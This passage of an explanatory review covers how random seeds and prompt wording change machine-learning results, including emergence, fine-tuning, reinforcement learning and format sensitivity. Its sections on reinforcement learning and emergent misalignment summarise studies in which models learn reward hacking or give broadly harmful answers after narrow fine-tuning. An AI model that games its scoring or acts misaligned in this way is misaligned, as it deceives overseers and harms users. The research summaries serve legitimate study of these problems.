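For example, β = 0.3 per day and D = 5 days give growth of 10% per day, and so do β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but infections would peak at about 6% of the population in the first and about 30% in the second. If a program fits the model to early data by gradually improving its estimates, the arbitrary starting values determine which forecast it produces. More early data of the same kind would hardly help.

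Similarly, if word overlap and grammar give the same answer on nearly all of a neural network's training sentences, using either gives nearly the same loss, so the seed can influence which one the network relies on.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data that affects every good model. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining with another seed would not remove the problem. When a training procedure is underspecified, by contrast, models that differ only in their seed fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all. Training several copies therefore helps to distinguish the two problems, although a fault that all copies share could come from the network's design rather than the data.

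How much accuracy varied among the 50 ResNet-50 networks depended heavily on the test. On heavily pixelated images, their accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times that on clean images. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A network's score on clean images barely predicted its score on altered ones.

Similar differences appeared in models closer to practical use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies differed more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. They also pre-trained BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and checked whether the ratings linked professions with gender. The correlation between those links and the share of women in each profession ranged from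 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the rating task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out that when ordinary scores can't distinguish between models, choosing the one that will generalise best requires additional assumptions. They also developed a method that searches for useful features that standard training ignores and combines them into one model, which did better on unfamiliar data for several image datasets. Changing the training procedure can therefore reduce the problem, but someone still has to supply information that the training data lack.

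### Runs that acquire a skill and runs that do not

The early studies used models that are very small by current standards, and later work has looked at how the seed's effect changes with model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Some researchers think such a skill becomes learnable at a particular size, while sceptics attribute the jump to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. Zhao and colleagues propose that the jump is often real for a single run, but that the probability of success changes gradually with size.

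One study trained small language models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The training examples had lengths up to 35, and the test examples had length 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As model size increased, more runs fell into the high-accuracy group.

A gradual rise in the chance that a training run succeeds can look like a sudden jump in ability as models get larger. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second and third sizes. Someone who trains only one model per size will probably see a jump too, and a different seed could move it to another size.

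No model with fewer than three layers managed the longer additions, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs failed until the models were larger. A researcher with only one run per size could easily mistake the size at which success becomes likely for the size at which it becomes possible.

To answer the sceptics, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the correct answer, and still found the two groups.

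Training larger language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer. (Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.) They then trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

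When exam questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they never learned to give a valid answer. At 10%, the copies split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more, where guessing would score 25%. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all copies scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached that score in every run with only 10% exam questions.

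The experiment is weaker evidence than 80 full training runs would be. The original model could already answer such questions, so the copies were relearning a skill with most of their weights intact. And the groups differed mainly in whether their copies had learned the answer format, so we can infer little about differences in knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to McCoy and colleagues' question by training small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, while other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the grammatical rule, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70% on new sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%, so the larger models applied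 their rule more consistently but differed more from one another.

The training loss of the 80 language-model runs gave no sign of such groups. It varied smoothly around a single peak.

A run that lacks a skill may also just be learning it more slowly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used saved copies of the PolyPythias models to find when each model learned certain skills. In one task, the model sees a sequence of digits, then the same sequence without its last digit, and has to supply the missing digit. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At both 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

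The probability of the correct digit usually stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, some attention heads, the units that each compute one pattern of attention, changed from spreading attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant digits. Baherwani and colleagues put the patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the copy saved just before the jump, and this produced most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that learning the patterns was the obstacle.

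Their main analysis tested each skill on a single prompt, so the exact timings are weak evidence about a broader ability. Still, the result suggests a reason for the two groups. If a skill depends on a pattern that networks find suddenly and at random times, then when training stops at a fixed step, some runs will have found the pattern and others won't.

### Do larger models become more alike?

Tests of individual skills cannot show whether models are becoming more alike overall. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that models assign to the next token. They used five seeds at each size of PolyPythias and measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

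KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over every token s that could come next, and p and q are the probabilities from the two models. The divergence is zero only if the models agree exactly, so it detects differences that a comparison of answers would miss. For example, if one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both would choose the same token, but the divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms.

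Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the difference between seeds went through four phases:

| Training step | Difference between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | How to use longer contexts |

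In the third phase, the models become less alike even though all of them get better at predicting the text. This can happen because models that start with similar predictions can improve in different ways. They would have to agree only if they all matched the true probabilities of the text exactly.

The comparison also suggests why size matters. Models that matched the true probabilities of the text perfectly would all give the same probabilities. Larger models can come closer to the true probabilities, which leaves them less room to differ from each other. In the smallest models, Fehlauer and colleagues found that the difference between seeds levelled off after the third phase and ended about as high as it had been before training. They suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities, but they did not test why.

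They also point out that the slow reconvergence begins at about the time when induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads might make training more stable, but the timing is weak evidence of this. As van der Wal and colleagues note, the learning rate in these runs also peaked at about step 2,000 and then fell, and the smaller updates could by themselves allow the models to reconverge.

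The reconvergence was uneven even in the larger models. Models trained with different seeds came to match closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they differed much more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the models differed more after full training than they had with random weights.

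## How much does the seed matter in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

After pre-training a language model on general text, developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These stages largely determine how the finished model behaves towards users. There are good reasons to expect their results to vary more between seeds than those of pre-training, and sometimes they do.

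### Why later training can be noisier

Pre-training averages over far more data than fine-tuning does. Each PolyPythias model trained for 143,000 steps, whereas a fine-tuning run may use a few thousand examples and fewer than 50 steps. A few unusual minibatches therefore have more influence on the result of fine-tuning, and training may stop while the model is still learning the new behaviour.

Fine-tuning also tends to add new weights that start from random values, like BERT's small classifier. Larger models often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product corrects it:

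W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 32, A and B together have about 260,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. The seed sets the starting values of A and the order of the examples.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the seeds. The classifier's initial weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variation in performance, and on small datasets many runs diverged partway through training.

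Reinforcement learning adds feedback. In supervised training, two seeds see the same examples in a different order. In reinforcement learning, each run learns from answers it wrote itself, so two runs soon have different training data. A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

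Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every answer in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose a model can solve a question only with a method that it tries in 2% of its answers. A group of eight answers will include the method about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). If one answer uses it and succeeds, that answer gets an A of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4. The method then becomes more common, so later groups are more likely to include it. The method may first appear almost immediately in one run and much later in another.

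Feedback can also make runs diverge when two methods are equally good. In a simple model of this, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this a thousand times. The share of red balls settles in every run, but it is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the first few draws largely decide where. If each red draw added two red balls instead of one, red would eventually dominate whatever happened at the start. So we should expect early luck to matter most for traits that the reward ignores.

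Researchers noticed the problem in reinforcement learning before they widely used reinforcement learning to train language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated robot ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A later experiment shows that the seed alone can cause runs to differ. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated robot to hover, and five runs with the same seed produced identical weights. Across five runs with different seeds, the final reward varied by about 7%.

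### Repeated runs on language models

Recent results for language models vary less between runs than earlier work suggests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train coding models with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation in accuracy was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. *DAGent* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight research agent with three seeds and found standard deviations below 1.6 points. The same training method performed best with every seed. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two runs of the same recipe differed by at most 2.1 points on every test except a set of difficult science questions, where they differed by 4.0.

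Some of this small variation comes from the testing itself. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three training runs of an agent with 8 billion weights. The runs were nearly identical, though one used a different learning rate. Their average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main tests and from 26.5% to 28.5% on others. Scores on the smaller individual tests varied by up to 5.3 points, but re-testing one finished model suggested that most of this was noise in the test results.

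These figures probably come from training recipes that already worked. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book about reinforcement learning on a few processors, complains that published papers leave out the failures. If researchers abandon unstable recipes before repeating them with other seeds, published seed studies will make training look more stable than it is in everyday practice.

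A small average variation can also be enough to reverse a comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. It trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with each method and tested the results on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 does:

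| Seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Variant, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | Variant, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

Which method scores higher on pass@1 depends on the seed. On pass@256 the variant scores higher with every seed, but the percentages appear to come from a test of 90 problems, so its lead would be only two to four problems. Seed 42, which the paper used for its main experiment, gives the variant its largest lead on both measures. It also gives both methods their highest pass@256, so comparing them under the same seed removes some of the noise.

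Across seeds, a model's behaviour can vary more than its accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with a reward for either accuracy or faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. It measured a "dependence gap", meant to show whether a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. With the faithfulness reward, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. This range may be narrower because a reward stabilises the traits it covers, but three runs per reward are too few to confirm this.

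Early luck would be especially worrying if the rare method were a way to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can find hacks that are rare at first and quickly amplify them. But the paper also uses a small number of earlier runs to predict when hacking will take over, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. Changing the training questions based on these predictions delayed hacking in new runs, so the timing is not pure chance.

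A small difference in the data can have a similar effect to a lucky early sample. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a very small share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to make some otherwise robust models start reward hacking during later reinforcement learning.

### One model fine-tuned three times

In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported much larger differences between seeds in supervised fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they taught several models to reason in Greek, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This one has about 36 billion weights but uses about 4 billion for any one token.

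Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained it with LoRA on about 59,000 questions with worked reasoning in Greek, then trained it twice more with only the seed changed. They tested all three versions with greedy decoding:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Requested answer line missing | Greek share of the reasoning (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
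| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

The average scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than the researchers had seen from any change they tested to the data or recipe. For example, training on the quarter of the examples with the best-structured reasoning instead of a random quarter had changed the score by only 0.5 points. They withdrew five conclusions they had drawn from differences smaller than 7.7 points.

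Chance errors on individual questions can't explain this. If the errors were independent, as they nearly were in Jordan's image networks, a test of 1,000 questions would give a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, but the measured standard deviation was 4.4. Most of the 7.5-point drop between seeds 42 and 43 came from logic, which accounts for about 6.9 points if the average weights mathematics, common sense and logic equally.

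The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, the model correctly identified 84.7% of the true statements with one seed but only 17.3% with another, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the false and unknown statements stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability. As with the BERT copies that followed a word-order shortcut, one change in behavior affected many answers at once.

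The same three models had all learned to reason in Greek every time, whereas the original model never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. Their consistency is partly a ceiling effect, because a measure that reaches 100% in every run can't show much variation. Reasoning length had no such ceiling, and the three models' medians were 132, 148 and 152 words.

The difference of 20 words between seeds is, in relative terms, about as large as the variation in accuracy. But it is tiny compared with the effect of fine-tuning, because the original model used about 1,010 words. The original model's accuracy was 77.2%, so the seed changed accuracy about as much as fine-tuning did. Whether a trait counts as stable therefore depends on the size of the effect that someone wants to detect.

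Three runs give only a rough idea of the true spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation σ, given a measured value s from n runs, is

s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) ≤ σ ≤ s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the two χ² values come from the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With s = 4.4 and n = 3, the interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The bell curve may also be the wrong description, since two good runs and one bad one could mean that training occasionally fails. The result also applies to one model and one recipe, and nobody knows whether sending tokens to different experts amplifies the effect of the seed.

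Averaging over more runs did show that one change to the recipe, adding training on ordinary conversations after the reasoning examples, probably lowered scores. Six versions trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while nine with the added training averaged 66.7%. The reasoning-only version scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. However, the versions also differed in their training data, and a stricter comparison that accounted for this was inconclusive.

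Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used reinforcement learning to reward the requested format directly in a related version of the model. The share of responses missing the answer line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no such improvement. They used the same seed for each reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding the format also makes this share consistent across seeds.

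### Emergent misalignment

Differences between seeds matter more when the trait is a tendency to cause harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws. When narrow fine-tuning leads to broadly harmful behaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably fine-tuning on insecure code makes models misaligned. They fine-tuned separate copies of 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure and secure code, generally with two seeds and for about 40 steps per run. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully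 aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version.

Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds. Three others met it with one seed, six never did, and one lacked results for the second seed. The table shows the gap in score for the five affected models and the last saved step at which the gap was not yet significant:

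| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last safe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 with both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 (second seed) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion weights) | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 (second seed) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 (second seed) |

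Three of these models showed significant misalignment with one seed but not the other, which does not by itself show that the seeds had different effects. All three had a gap in the same direction with both seeds, and Llama's first result only just missed significance (p = 0.051, with a cut-off of 0.05). For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points, so the difference of 0.95 points between its seeds could easily be measurement noise.

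Another possible explanation, based on the last column, is that the seed affects when misalignment appears more than whether it can appear, much as it affected when the PolyPythias models learned a skill. Misalignment appeared by the middle of training or soon after in the two consistently affected models, but only near the end in the other three, where a slightly slower run might have stopped before reaching it. Longer runs with more seeds would test this.

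Other results from Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a systematic cause. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models. Larger models tended to be more affected, but this pattern depends heavily on a few very large models. In five of the seven affected runs on insecure code, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. If luck were the main factor, changing the data or the length of training should not have such consistent effects.

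In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a way for a model to learn the narrow task without the broader harm. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. A promising alternative would be a run with both a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score than another run.

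On a test of 24 questions, some runs seemed better by 16 to 17 points out of 100. On the largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions, the biggest advantage fell to between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Zhang and colleagues found no clearly better-aligned solution, and runs that fitted the harmful advice more closely were generally more misaligned. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw harmful answers.

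This suggests that the data and the starting model largely determine misalignment in their setting, and that a run is unlikely to avoid it by chance. But Zhang and colleagues varied learning schedules rather than seeds, and used only one model and one dataset for this experiment. All their runs may have ended in the same region, and there may be better solutions that none of their schedules could reach.

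Some evidence also suggests that misaligned models share a mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model separately on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each moved the model's internal state towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, an overlap that chance alone would almost never produce. In the finance version, replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut harmful answers from 51% to 13%, while replacing random heads had no such effect. Because all three versions had the same starting weights, the result shows that different harmful data can act through the same parts of one model, but not how much the seed matters.

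Two seeds could give similar results because of the same superficial quirk in the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. But after the researchers evened out one of these properties without changing the meaning of the examples, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

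Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rate also depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. They tracked eight kinds of harmful behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Two seeds could therefore produce equal rates even if the models had learned different behaviours.

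## How much do prompt wording and layout change the answer?

A model's weights are fixed after training, but its answers still depend on how the user writes the prompt. The model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the wording or punctuation changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Early studies reported enormous effects. Later work suggests that much of the reported effect came from how researchers scored the answers, although part of it is real.

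### Rewording a request and changing it

In this section, a model is prompt-sensitive only if its answers change after edits that leave the request the same. For example, a user can write "PASSAGE" for "Passage", replace a colon with a dash, reorder the solved examples, or write "Name the capital of France" instead of "What is the capital of France?" If a doctor adds a symptom to a medical question, the request itself changes, and the answer probably ought to change too.

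Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn this into two conditions. Prompts with the same intent should give the same distribution of answers, and prompts with different intents should give different distributions. Without the second condition, a model that gave one fixed answer to everything would get a perfect mark. They assign each answer a value and split the variance of these values into three shares:

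1 = intent share + phrasing share + remainder

Suppose we ask a model to estimate the fare for a short taxi ride and a long one, wording each question in two ways. Its average answers to the two wordings are £10 and £14 for the short ride and £30 and £34 for the long one, and repeated answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of £2. The variance is then 100 between rides, 4 between wordings and 4 between repeats. Intent, meaning which ride we ask about, accounts for about 93% of the total variance, and phrasing accounts for about 4%.

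### Punctuation, spacing and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of layout alone, keeping the solved examples and their order the same. They wrote rules that generate many formats for the same prompt by varying capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random and computed the format spread, the best format's accuracy minus the worst format's.

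The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Later papers usually quote the maximum of 76 points, which came from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Tiny edits could have effects this large. When the task was to sort short passages by the type of stereotype they contain, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

Testing more formats can widen the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats, but cannot narrow it. If accuracy across formats follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the expected spread is about 8 points for ten formats and about 14 for 320. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56, but the two models are hard to compare because the researchers scored GPT-3.5 differently.

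In the 88-point case, a task with two choices, accuracy was 92% in the best format and 4% in the worst. Guessing would give about 50%, so at 4% the model could presumably still tell the two choices apart well but nearly always gave the wrong one. A low score in one format is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks a skill.

Sclar and colleagues found no formats that were good in general. If one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They also could not expect to find the best format through a series of small improvements. When they made two small edits in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores came in random order.

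In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how paraphrasing instructions affects performance, using 20 models and 6.5 million test instances. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand and kept about 200 paraphrases per task. For 14 other tasks, they used paraphrases written by people. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%.

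To check whether paraphrases also changed which model came out best, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models identically. If two paraphrases rank three models in opposite orders, each model's ranks add up to 4 and W is 0. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, one model came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

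Some of this reshuffling was noise, because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to swap the ranks of two closely matched models. But the differences were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks, so noise can't explain all of them.

### Separators, medical questions and long documents

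Prompts often contain a few solved examples before the real question. Their order can matter a great deal, which is why Sclar and colleagues kept it fixed. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between one example and the next. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam:

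| Model | Gap between best and worst separator (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

By choosing the separator, they could put any of the three open models in first place.

The gap between GPT-4o's accuracy with "@" (79%) and with "?" (33%) overstates how much the separator usually matters. Its average accuracy over all 30 separators was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be a little under 6 points.

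Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset and tested five models on them. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, all of them old by 2026 standards. One program replaced medical terms with synonyms and another rearranged the sentences. Alkaeed reports that the models usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In a question about a 72-year-old smoker with a long-standing cough, one model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text and the synonym version, but answered "pulmonary edema" when the sentences were rearranged.

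The study also illustrates how hard it is to replace words automatically without changing the meaning. One of its sample replacements turns "auscultation", which means listening to the body, into "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. If a model makes an error after a substitution like that, the changed meaning may be the cause.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the facts from training, and presented the same facts as headed lists, plain lines, prose or tables. The models read between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text, then answered questions about it.

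Up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall was close to perfect and layout hardly mattered. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply, and the size of the drop depended on the layout. For one model, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts reached 48 points at 128,000 tokens. Near a model's limit, the main new failure was refusing to answer, which rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. Some layouts use 22% to 37% more tokens than plain lines, so they could bring a model closer to its limit. But the best layout for one model was sometimes the worst for another, so the extra tokens explain at most part of the differences between layouts.

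In another experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. With 80 rules, no model ever followed all of them, whatever the layout. Even a model with a 95% chance of following each rule, independently of the others, would follow all of them in about 60% of its responses with 10 rules, but in fewer than 2% with 80. With 160 rules, their placement in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or the user's message mattered at least as much as their layout. Moving them helped two models, harmed two and made no difference to the fifth.

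### How much is due to rigid scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. A different prompt may lead a model to express the same answer differently, and a rigid scoring program may then mark it wrong. For example, a program that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

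Scoring by probabilities can also misidentify a model's answer. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often skip the written answer and check which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. One template that Hua and colleagues used tells the model to reply with "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so all four letters have very low probabilities as the first token, and the most probable letter may not be the one the model would go on to write.

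Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set and greedy decoding. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods where these were available. They also had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 values with so small a standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

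Human markers agreed closely with the judge on whether answers were correct, which is evidence against the stability being an artifact of a lenient judge that accepts nearly everything. The judge still adds some noise. Gemini's standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged them itself.

Better scoring made the rankings of the models more stable, but it worked less well on harder questions. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings that different templates gave for the same four open models. The last column comes from human marking of 50 questions per test, all answered by Gemma-2:

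| Test | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict for all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

For GPQA, Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90, but that figure includes three commercial models. If these are clearly better than the open models, they will rank at the top under every template, which raises the correlation without making the order of the open models more stable.

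The last column shows the main remaining effect: individual answers can change while the average score stays steady, as with networks trained from different seeds. On nearly half of the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Across all six tests, 73% of questions were either right with every template or wrong with every template. Results usually differ much less often between two particular templates than this suggests, because one exception among the 12 is enough to keep a question out of the 73%. On ARC-Challenge, the agreement statistics imply that switching between two templates changes whether the answer is right on only about 4% of questions.

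The objection applies strongly to the early measurements. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared answer probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many of their tasks. When Hua and colleagues rescored Llama-2-7B-Chat, a close relative of the models Sclar and colleagues tested, its standard deviation across prompts fell from 14 points to 1.8. The scoring method also mattered in Sclar and colleagues' own results. Removing the colons in the stereotype task raised accuracy by 78 points when they compared probabilities, but when they checked how the written answer began, the version with colons did better, by 61% to 33%.

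It is less clear how far the objection applies to Su and colleagues' separators, because the multiple-choice prompts that Hua and colleagues rescored contained no solved examples. The objection probably explains little of Eliav's result. The answers there were mostly names and numbers, which have few synonyms, and a refusal is a real change in behaviour. It can't explain the questions on which human markers found a right answer with one template and a wrong one with another.

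Rigid scoring is also sometimes the right test. In Alkaeed's example, the diagnosis stayed correct when words were replaced with synonyms, but the model renamed the output field "answer" to "My answer is". The change would hardly matter to a doctor, but hospital software that looks for the original field name would not find it.

### Why the same meaning can lead to different answers

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how far apart these states are for two prompts with the same meaning. They treat the log probability of the next token y as a smooth function of the hidden state h. If the two prompts give states h₀ and h₁, and Δh = h₁ − h₀ is small, then

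log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y|h₀) · Δh

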